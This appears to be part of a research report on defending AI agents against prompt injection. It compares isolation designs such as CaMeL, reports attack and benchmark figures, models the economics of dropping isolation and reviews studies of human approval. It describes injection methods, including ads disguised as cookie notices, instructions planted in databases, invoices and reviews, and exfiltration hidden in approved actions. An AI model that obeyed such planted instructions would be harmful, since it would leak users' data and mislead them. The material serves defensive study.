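Plans with branches give attackers another opening. An agent that operates a web browser can't know in advance what each page will look like, so its plan might include closing a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The agent follows its plan and clicks on the ad, so the attack works without an injected instruction.

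*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that an attack of this kind worked against a CaMeL-style agent. Checking the page's underlying code stopped the attack for simple banners, where a frame marked the banner as an advertisement, but failed when the attacker could replace that frame with one for a cookie notice. An attack that altered the image's pixels got past the strongest check, in which one model examined the page's code and another the screenshot.

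The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, another sent messages, and the third coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

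The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan with an extra step to email the applicants' details to the attacker.

The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. After that, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded. Their example shows that a deployer can't assume a system is isolated just because each of its parts is.

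Both CaMeL and the dual-model pattern also trust whatever the user types, including hostile text that an attacker has persuaded the user to paste into a request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list this among CaMeL's limitations and propose screening the user's request too.

### How isolated agents do under attack

Adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences tested in a 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which raises the question of whether they also break isolation. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker, a language model that writes an injection and tries to improve it over six rounds. The model receives feedback only on whether and how often the injection worked, and it isn't told which defence it faces.

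The defences that depend on recognising an attack did much worse against the adaptive attacker than against a fixed list of attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a classifier called PIGuard blocked every attack on the list, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacker's attempts succeeded. Against DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions but also uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

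CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall. Ma and colleagues explain that it tracks where data comes from, so rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker as long as the policies are correct. This is good evidence for the main claim about isolation, but the attacker was fairly weak, with six rounds and no knowledge of the design. An attacker who knew the target was running CaMeL would probably stop rewording instructions and look for a missing policy or a branch to steer.

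Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested something closer to this in *CapLite*, by planting a record that matched the user's own description of the item the agent was to act on, so that the agent might pick the wrong one. The attack succeeded in 49 of 104 attempts against undefended agents and in 2 of 104 against CaMeL. Two successes are too few to show much about how often such attacks would work, but they show that CaMeL with its developers' own policies doesn't stop every such attack.

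### What isolation costs

Much of the testing uses AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with accompanying injections. CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Losing seven percentage points would be a small sacrifice for a guarantee.

Other teams have found much larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL lost more tasks than any other defence on four of the five models they tested.

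Xu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of isolation in the most detail, using 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model. Without a defence, 2,322 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL solved only 24.9% of tasks, while undefended agents solved 59.4%. It also used an average of 93.7k tokens per run, compared with 28.0k for undefended agents. Because it completed fewer tasks too, it used about six times as many tokens per task completed under attack.

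These drawbacks come largely from having to plan without seeing the data. An ordinary agent opens a file, sees what is in it and decides what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that will handle the file correctly before anything has opened it. If the code doesn't run, the model tries again, up to ten times, and each attempt uses more tokens. With Granite-4.2-8B, one of the models, CaMeL had no working program in 68% of runs.

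When CaMeL's model writes a bad program, the user usually just doesn't get the task done. Xu and colleagues contrast this with Progent, a defence in which the model writes rules for what the agent may do. A mistake in those rules can let an attack through, and 676 attacks succeeded against Progent.

It isn't clear which of these results a deployer should expect. The SecureClaw and CapLite papers both propose rivals to CaMeL, so neither is a neutral source on it, and the results depend heavily on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who were trying to extend CaMeL, tested it on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks and found that it reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

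That suggests better models are better at planning without seeing untrusted data. Xu and colleagues found no clear trend among their 15 models, so the improvement may appear only among much more capable ones. If the improvement continues, progress in AI will reduce the drawbacks of isolation while making models more robust, and deployers will have less reason to avoid isolation.

Looser isolation designs reduce task success less. In Wen, Xiao and colleagues' *AGENTSYS* (2026), the main agent gives each tool call to a separate worker, which reads the result and returns only the requested values in a set format. The main agent can still change its plan as it goes. Undefended agents solved 63.54% of AgentDojo's tasks, and the full AgentSys design, which also checks the workers' actions, solved 64.36%. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time against the full design and 2.19% of the time when it used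 only the separate workers.

Such a design may suit many deployers better than CaMeL does, but it lacks CaMeL's guarantee because the main agent still chooses its next step after reading values that an attacker may have influenced.

### What isolation adds to a model that already resists

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) is one of the more direct tests of what isolation adds to a model that already ignores nearly every injection. Cheng and Tsao ran 22,899 different attacks against gpt-5-mini in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The attacks had all worked in an earlier Microsoft contest to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. With no added defence, 649 of them (2.83%) succeeded.

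The researchers then tried two defences against those 649 attacks. One split the agent into a reader that could not send email and an actor that could. The reader summarised the messages for the actor, which never saw the originals. The other defence made the model put its summary into a form with fixed fields, such as sender and subject, which tends to strip out an attacker's persuasive wording.

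| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no added defence | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, summary in fixed fields | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, summary in fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

The top row shows 100% because the test included only attacks that had already worked. Language models don't always respond the same way twice, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence. This makes the effect of the fixed fields hard to judge, but the effect of splitting the agent is too large for this to explain.

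Even so, isolation alone does not explain the zero in the bottom row. Cheng and Tsao used a pattern-matching program to look for traces of the attacks, such as email addresses and common trigger phrases, in the summaries that reached the actor. The program, which was set to record these traces without blocking them, found them in 63.7% of cases. The actor therefore received roughly 413 summaries containing some of the attacker's material but never acted on that material.

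Some of that material was probably harmless out of context, but the actor's resistance may also have helped. Willison's version of the pattern would not have let the actor read the summaries. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks written to survive summarising, which a competent attacker would try next.

The results fit the layered view well. The model stopped about 97% of attacks that had worked on older systems, and splitting the agent stopped nearly all of the rest. But a deployer might not bother with isolation, because it lowered the success rate across all 22,899 attacks by less than three percentage points.

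The measured benefit of isolation is even smaller for the best current models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the success rate of injections from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, an older model, and from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5. For GPT-5.5, the rate was already zero without CaMeL. A deployer who looked only at GPT-5.5's results would see that CaMeL stopped the agent from completing many tasks and didn't prevent any attacks.

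The researchers warn against reading the result that way, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. Isolation adds almost no protection against ready-made injections that the model already ignores, but it may add a great deal against an attacker as strong as the one that beat Opus 5. This could be tested by running a frontier model inside CaMeL against such an attacker.

In *Parallax*, Joel Fokou tests his protections by assuming that the attack on the model has already succeeded. He first tried the usual test, with a model in control of the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request whether the protections were on or off, so the test could not show whether they had any effect. He then removed the model and sent 280 harmful actions directly to the software that decides what the agent may do.

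With its default settings, the software blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions. With the strictest settings it blocked all 280, along with 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

These figures probably overstate how well the design works. Early tests exposed gaps in the rules, which Fokou closed before the final run, so the final score partly measures how well the rules stop attacks that helped shape them. Much of the protection also came from classifier approval rather than isolation. In his breakdown of the blocked attacks, fixed rules stopped 43, pattern-matching and a trained classifier together stopped 163, and a separate language model stopped 73.

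Fokou's method of testing the boundary with the model removed is more valuable than the score. He writes that the models' perfect refusals are "precisely the condition that creates complacency". He did not study deployers, so this is a prediction about them, not a finding. But his failed first test shows how complacency could arise. A careful developer who compared a robust agent with and without isolation would see no attacks succeed in either case, and might conclude that the isolation was unnecessary. Testing the boundary without the model would correct that mistake.

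Fokou also notes that users have a motive to turn off software that keeps blocking legitimate work, as happened with overzealous antivirus programs. A deployer who removes isolation after adopting a better model may be doing so out of frustration with the interruptions, rather than because the model is more robust.

### Decisions that isolation leaves to the model

Most of these designs restrict an agent's actions but do little to control what it tells the user. Suppose someone asks for a summary of hotel reviews, and one review contains an instruction to recommend a particular hotel. In CaMeL, the quarantined model reads the reviews and writes the summary. If it follows the instruction, the agent will carry out its plan correctly but show the user a false recommendation. The interpreter won't block this because the agent has taken no unauthorised action.

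Designers acknowledge that isolation doesn't stop attacks that only change what an agent says. Xu and colleagues excluded 20 attack cases from their success rates because the attacker only wanted a certain sentence to appear in the final answer, which CapLite doesn't prevent. Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, and Fokou relies on the model's own training to handle misleading text.

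The harm can go beyond a bad recommendation. Willison describes a summary that contains instructions for the user to copy a block of scrambled text and paste it into a website. The text contains the user's private data, so by pasting it the user gives the attacker data that the agent could not send itself.

A deployer who cares whether the quarantined model's summaries are true would want that model to be well trained against injection, whatever its size. CaMeL's developers suggest that it could be smaller and cheaper, perhaps running on the user's own computer, because it only extracts and summarises. That is reasonable if the only concern is unauthorised actions.

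The other large gap is in tasks where the agent must decide what to do from what it reads, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. At one end, the user gives a new address and asks the agent to update it. In the middle, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. At the far end, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

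An attacker who can edit the to-do list only has to add an item. The new item doesn't need to look like an attack, because the other items are instructions too. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, attacks from the fixed list succeeded 87.5% of the time on tasks of this kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more specific kinds.

Three of the defences that limit an agent's actions, including Progent and DRIFT, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task, partly by preventing the agent from doing the work. For many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT gave the agent read-only permission, so it could open the to-do list but do little or none of what was on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* presents this as the basic trade-off, since its patterns work by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

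CapLite normally fixes every action that changes something before the agent reads any untrusted content. Xu and colleagues give a rough estimate of the effect of relaxing this rule. When they let CapLite add such actions afterwards, the share of tasks it solved when not under attack rose from 25.6% to 27.7%, but 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, where none had before.

A separate test kept the fixed plan but removed the check that each recipient, amount or destination matched the user's request. The share of tasks solved rose by 5.6 percentage points, and 106 attacks succeeded. These attack rates are low, but the attacks came from a fixed list and the models were small. Once an agent is allowed to choose its actions after reading a stranger's text, the success rate of attacks again depends on how well the model resists and how well the attacker writes.

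## Economic theory: when a more robust model makes isolation less worth buying

In Cheng and Tsao's test, splitting the agent in two lowered the overall success rate of attacks by less than three percentage points. Whether that reduction justifies the isolation depends on how many attacks arrive, how much damage each successful one does and how much the isolation costs. Economists have studied such choices for decades. Their work shows that a sensible deployer may give up isolation as AI models improve, and that this sometimes leaves people worse off.

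### The deployer's choice

Suppose a deployer expects n attacks a year, each of which succeeds with probability p and does L dollars of damage when it succeeds. Without isolation, the expected loss is n·p·L a year. Isolation removes a fraction f of that loss and costs c a year, including the value of the tasks that the isolated agent fails to complete. It pays for itself when

n·p·L·f > c

A lower p reduces the left side and may leave the right side unchanged, so a more robust model weakens the case for isolation. This can happen even when the deployer is neither careless nor too trusting.

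In this fictional example, a company faces 100 attacks a year, loses $50,000 to each one that succeeds, and can remove 90% of the loss with isolation that costs $60,000 a year. The values of p in the table are real attack success rates from the Gray Swan tests that Anthropic reported in July: 3.1% for one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% for up to 15 attempts on Opus 5, and 0.2% for one attempt on Opus 5.

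| p | Yearly loss without isolation | Yearly loss with isolation | Saving | Worth $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | $155,000 | $15,500 | $139,500 | Yes |
| 2.0% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| 0.2% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | No |

The company breaks even on isolation when p is about 1.3%. It should isolate an agent that runs Sol. Whether it should isolate one that runs Opus 5 depends on how many times each attacker tries. Isolation wastes $51,000 a year if each tries only once, but is worth buying if each tries 15 times.

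### Lowering the chance of a loss and lowering its size

In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker named the two kinds of spending in this example: self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. Training a model against injection is self-protection, while a sandbox that limits what a fooled agent can reach is mostly self-insurance. The match isn't perfect, because real security measures often do both, as *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) points out. For example, an agent that cannot send email is harder to attack successfully and does less damage if an attack succeeds. This overlap doesn't affect the formula, since f can cover either effect.

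*Economic Insecurity, Individual Behavior and Social Policy* (Gill and Ilahi, 2000) sets out Ehrlich and Becker's best-known results, which are about market insurance, the kind people buy from an insurer. Market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so when premiums rise, people do more to limit the size of their own losses. Market insurance and self-protection can be complements, because people who make a loss less likely may get a lower premium. Neither result is about whether self-protection displaces self-insurance, so neither establishes that robust models displace isolation.

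Another part of their model is more relevant. As Gill and Ilahi explain, self-insurance doesn't get cheaper when the loss gets rarer. A farmer who builds a grain store against crop failure pays for it in good years and bad. For someone who cares only about average losses, the model's condition for the best amount of self-insurance simplifies to

L′(c) = −1/p

Here p is the chance of a loss in the period, c is spending on self-insurance, and L′(c) is the change in the size of the loss from one more dollar of spending. The last dollar must reduce the loss by $10 if the chance of a loss is 10%, and by $100 if the chance is 1%, which fewer measures can do. People who dislike risk will spend more than this rule implies, but they too will spend less as the loss becomes rarer.

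Gill and Ilahi add that rare losses favour market insurance, because premiums fall with the risk. A company with a very robust model might therefore prefer a cyber-insurance policy to a sandbox. Ehrlich and Yin, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, write that in health, self-protection can be a substitute for market insurance or a complement to it, depending on whether insurers monitor people's efforts and reward them. Similarly, an insurer that checked whether agents were isolated and charged less if they were would restore some of the company's reason to isolate them.

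Later economists have studied self-protection and self-insurance together, without market insurance. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) describes an island that builds dikes to make floods rarer and stockpiles food to make them less harmful. If a flood comes every six years, the islanders have five dry years to fill the stockpile. If higher dikes reduce floods to one every eleven years, they have ten dry years and can put aside half as much food each year. Self-protection makes self-insurance easier, so the two can support each other. But isolating an agent is less like filling the stockpile, because isolation prevents some tasks and uses extra computing whether or not anyone attacks.

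Ihori and McGuire also find that the stockpile can displace the dikes. If one branch of government builds the dikes and another fills the stockpile, and the builders ignore how much their dikes save the stockpilers, the government may stop building dikes altogether. Responsibility for AI agents is similarly split, with developers training the models and deployers isolating the agents. If every deployer isolated its agents well, developers might see less reason to pay for training against injection.

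The choice also depends on how a company measures risk. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, compares two measures that financial firms use. Value-at-Risk at the 95% level is the loss that a company expects not to exceed in 95 years out of 100. If the chance of any loss is below 5%, Value-at-Risk is already zero, so making the loss smaller cannot improve it. Chong shows that the best plan under this measure is to do nothing, to lower only the chance of a loss, or to lower only its size, but never to combine the two. Tail Value-at-Risk averages over the worst 5% of outcomes, so it always takes the size of the loss into account, and the best plan under it can include both.

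A company that aims for "less than a 5% chance of a breach this year" is in effect using Value-at-Risk. Once its model meets the target, it has no further use for isolation, however bad a breach would be. But the target is harder to meet than the benchmark figures might suggest. If 100 attacks each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 18%.

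### How deployers respond when the developer spends more

In the model closest to the worry about AI agents, one developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that both the developer and the firms can pay for extra safety training, and that only the firms lose money when the model misbehaves. The developer moves first. Each firm then works out how much safety is worth paying for in total and makes up whatever the developer hasn't provided:

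firm's own investment = max(0, total the firm wants − developer's contribution)

If a firm wants 100 units of safety and the developer provides 60, the firm adds 40; if the developer provides 130, the firm adds nothing. So firms cut back as the developer does more, and sometimes stop, but total safety never falls. Tsoy's result supports the claim that firms replace their own protection with the developer's, and counts against the claim that they end up less safe.

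The result is less reassuring for isolation because it assumes that the developer and the firm both invest in safety training, so that a unit of the developer's investment can replace a unit of the firm's. A sandbox limits the damage from attacks that training doesn't stop, so training can't fully replace it. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and attackers who adapt. Even within the model, the developer that firms rely on may invest less than would be best for the industry, because it can't charge them for the full benefit.

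### When dropping isolation raises harm

If isolation prevents 90% of the damage, a tenfold fall in p exactly makes up for removing it. In the example, the company could replace an isolated agent running Sol with an unisolated one running Opus 5. At the single-attempt rates, its expected loss would fall from $15,500 a year to $10,000, and it would also save the $60,000. When attackers get 15 attempts, Sol's rate is 20.0% and Opus 5's is 2.0%, so the expected loss is $100,000 either way.

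A smaller improvement can increase the harm from attacks even if the company gets every figure right. Suppose p falls from 1.5% to 1.2%, just past the break-even point. The company drops isolation, and its expected loss from attacks rises from $7,500 to $60,000. But the company is still better off, because its total cost, including isolation, falls from $67,500 to $60,000. If the company bears the whole loss and knows p, a better model can never increase this total, because the company can always keep its isolation.

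That guarantee no longer holds if other people bear part of the loss. The company's customers may suffer when its agent leaks their records, and a hijacked agent can send new injections to other people's agents. Suppose the company bears only a third of the damage. When p is 2.0%, isolation would save $90,000 in total, well above its $60,000 cost. But it would save the company only $30,000, so the company doesn't isolate.

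Suppose an earlier model had a p of 5%. The company's share of the saving from isolation was then $75,000, so it isolated its agent. When the better model lowers p to 2.0%, the company stops isolating, and expected losses from attacks rise from $25,000 to $100,000. The company no longer spends $60,000 on isolation, but the total cost to everyone still rises from $85,000 to $100,000, even though the model is better and the company made no mistakes.

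*Pricing and Investments in Internet Security* (2011) describes a related problem among internet users. Users who decide alone how much to spend on security count only their own benefit, not the protection their spending gives others. They may therefore spend nothing in cases where a group deciding together would have spent something. Economists disagree about how large such effects are in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that theory predicts excessive risk-taking by companies that don't bear the consequences, but that the empirical evidence is mixed. It adds that companies may lose customers' trust if they release unsafe products, which discourages such risk-taking.

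Companies may also underestimate p. Suppose that 98 of 100 attackers use ready-made injections that work 0.2% of the time, and the other two are as good as the automated attacker that beat Opus 5 about 91% of the time in coding tests. The average p is then about 2.0%, which makes isolation worth buying again, but a company that relied on the benchmark for ready-made attacks would have dropped it. The saving from isolation is proportional to the average p, so a few very capable attackers can add more to it than all the others combined.

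Short tests can mislead in the same way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attacks could make models leak secrets despite various defences. One defence, the sandwich, puts the developer's instructions both before and after the untrusted text. It leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds but in 3.8% over 277 rounds, and the worst leaks became far more serious. In the example, isolation would be worth $18,000 a year based on the shorter test and $171,000 based on the longer one. The sandwich is a prompting method, not a form of training, so the size of the error may not carry over to a trained model.

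A deployer that trusts the model more may also let the agent reach more, as Anthropic has done with Claude, and this can raise L. In the example, with p at 0.2%, isolation is worth buying again once L exceeds about $333,000. A company could easily pass that point by widening an agent's access. This needn't cause harm if the company then reconsiders isolation, but it may keep its decision not to isolate the agent, made when the agent could do less.

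Researchers in other fields call this kind of response risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety features by driving more dangerously, though later studies of seat-belt laws generally found smaller effects.

Deployers that use the same model also share its weaknesses, so their agents tend to fail together. A thousand companies like the one in the example, all running Opus 5 without isolation, would expect total losses of $10 million a year if p were 0.2%. If their failures always coincided, they might have four years without losses and then lose $50 million at once. This doesn't change any single company's expected loss, so it gives none of them an extra reason to isolate. Insurers would struggle to help, because they rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. The damage could well exceed $50 million if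 there weren't enough specialists to help everyone recover.

### Whether training and isolation are complements

Security engineers tend to reject choosing between defences. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes the layers as complementary, meaning that each catches failures the others miss, and says that designers shouldn't treat them as substitutes. Economists, however, call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Two layers can easily catch different failures and still be substitutes in the economic sense, because strengthening one can make the other less valuable.

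The usual argument for layers is that if they fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their individual miss rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. Suppose isolation stops nine in ten of the attacks that fool the model. The share of single attempts that do damage then falls from 3.1% to 0.31% with Sol, and from 0.2% to 0.02% with Opus 5. Isolation works equally well in both cases, but it saves $139,500 with Sol and only $9,000 with Opus 5. So even independent layers are substitutes in the economist's sense, which probably explains some of the disagreement about whether robust models discourage isolation.

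Layers that fail on the same actions are worth even less in combination. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 560 agent actions that a check should block. One check applied 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models used as judges.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
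|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed almost independently, while the two judges often missed the same actions. Some of this overlap may occur because certain actions are hard for any judge to recognise, but Yang couldn't determine how much.

Yang also found that a check's own score is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under a stricter definition of a miss, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. By the same logic, a deployer can't tell how much training adds to an isolated agent from the model's attack success rate alone. The benefit depends on whether the training stops the attacks that would get past the isolation.

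Yang's judges inspected actions proposed by others, so the study doesn't directly measure how a model's trained resistance combines with isolation. It suggests that adding a language-model classifier to a trained language model may help less than the multiplication implies, and that a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement would overlap less with the training. Yang also didn't adapt the attacks to the checks, and points out that an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection from areas they weren't written to cover.

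Anthropic says the probes and the classifier in auto mode are independent, because the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out, so an attack has to defeat each separately. This is better than having two judges look at the same text. But both layers rely on learned judgements, and putting them at different points in the system doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. Checking the claim would require comparing how often attacks get past each layer alone with how often they get past both. No attack got past both in the browser tests of Opus 5, and with so few failures there is little to compare.

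*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* offers some evidence on stacking defences that all rely on the model. Used alone, each had at least one leak that scored 0.9 or higher for severity. Stacked, they still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10. A filter on the model's output, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks on its own.

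Training and isolation can also be complements in the economist's sense, most simply if a robust model makes isolation less disruptive. An agent that ignores injections attempts fewer forbidden actions, so a strict policy blocks it less often and interrupts its user less. This effect alone is probably small. In the example, going from Sol to Opus 5 would mean about three fewer blocked attacks a year. Most interruptions probably come from ordinary work, so a model would have to stay within the policy more reliably during that work to reduce them much.

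Peters-Gill and colleagues' results with CaMeL suggest that a more capable model may reduce the cost much more, though that benefit comes from capability rather than resistance to injection. With p at 0.2%, the company should keep its isolation if the yearly cost falls from $60,000 to less than $9,000. Chong mentions that costs may also fall when two measures share preparatory work. For example, a company that lists everything its agent can reach can use the list both to design a sandbox and to choose realistic injections for testing the model.

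Training and isolation are also complements for a deployer who won't use an agent unless the risk is very low. Suppose a hospital has the same costs as the company in the example but will accept an expected loss of no more than $5,000 a year. At the single-attempt rates, it can't use Sol even with isolation ($15,500), or Opus 5 without it ($10,000). It can use Opus 5 with isolation, which lowers the expected loss to $1,000. If the agent's work is worth more to the hospital than the $60,000, the more robust model makes isolation worth buying.

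## Experiments and interviews: how well people confirm an agent's actions

In the example of the company deciding whether to isolate its agent, isolation removed 90% of the expected loss. Many deployers rely on human confirmation instead, and its value depends on how many harmful actions people refuse. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, and with an expected loss of $100,000 a year, confirmation would save the company $13,600 a year, minus the cost of the time employees spent approving actions. If people generally refuse so few harmful actions, a deployer who drops confirmation because the model seems robust loses very little protection.

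### One dangerous command among many ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

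Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, while the classifier in auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

These figures also show how much a person would add to the classifier. The testers and the classifier must both have blocked 137 of the same commands, so a system that required approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed. They did worse on the commands where a second check would have been most useful, although six catches are too few to say how much worse.

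Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who click without reading get through more prompts, and so make up more of the testers late in a session. Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning testers to see the dangerous command early or late.

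People probably caught fewer dangerous commands in this test than they would in real use. A tester loses nothing by approving a command that wipes somebody else's practice code, and may reasonably assume the whole environment is disposable. Developers whose own files were at risk would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It reports how many dangerous commands each side caught but not how many harmless ones each side refused, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

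These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The classifier's score is roughly in line with its results in a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Still, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how a careful engineer would do on a live system, and Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

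### Injections are harder to spot

The experiment was about dangerous commands in general, not prompt injection. A command to erase a disk looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, but an action caused by an injection may look ordinary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so a user could read the whole request carefully and still approve it.

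In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice this kind of manipulation. They had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant, using agents that the researchers had compromised. In five of the nine scenarios they used prompt injection, for example by hiding a note in an applicant's CV. In the others they tampered with the agent's memory or tools. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

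Of the participants who saw a general warning at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure. The figure was 20% for those who saw a reminder next to each of the agent's answers, and 25% for those who had to acknowledge an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. The other three-quarters of the alert group reported nothing odd. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the three groups, so the gap between the reminder and the alert is uncertain. The IT professionals noticed slightly less than everyone else.

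Li and colleagues' figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's because they measure what people noticed rather than what they approved. Still, they suggest that an obviously dangerous command is one of the easier things for a person to catch. This matters for rules such as Meta's, which lets an agent combine all three risky abilities if a person approves its actions.

The study's timing also counts against the view that robust models have made people careless. It came out in February 2026, months before Opus 5, and its attacks worked almost every time on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Yet 97% of participants had moderate to high trust in AI to do its tasks correctly. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer screen, found that people were just as willing to delegate tasks after watching agents under attack, possibly because they hadn't noticed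 the attacks. People already trusted agents that were easy to fool, so a more robust model could have reduced their vigilance only a little.

### When people can see what they are approving

People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, without any attacker involved, and included reading the user's private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

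One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions automatically and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the person was asked |
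|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The result in the first row is far better than 13.6%. Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Some of the approvals weren't mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful.

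In the second row, the reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions, but the people who received its warnings still approved almost half of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions.

The result for written rules is directly relevant to isolation because a "never" rule holds even when the user isn't paying attention. Participants could have set one for each category, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have had no downside in this test, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". As a result, a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

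Participants didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable not to commit in advance. But they were offered a firm limit and mostly preferred to rely on their own attention, which then failed. They did this even though nobody had told them that the agent was robust. Some deployers may likewise neglect isolation because they don't want to commit to a rule before seeing the cases.

Yan's participants had no real money or data at stake. Yan also added some people to the rules group later without random assignment, though the results were similar when they were left out. Yan can't explain why people who had written an "ask" rule approved so much more.

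### Fatigue or trust

People may approve an agent's actions carelessly because they are tired of confirmation prompts or because they trust the agent. The cause matters to the dispute about robust models because prompts tire people whether the model is weak or strong, but if the cause is trust, each improvement in the model could make its users less careful.

Anthropic recorded how many prompts each tester had already seen, so its experiment can detect fatigue, at least roughly. But it neither measured nor varied what testers thought of the agent, so the experiment can't detect trust. Yan's experiment can't separate fatigue from trust either, because all the participants supervised the same scripted agent and the three designs differed in much more than the number of prompts.

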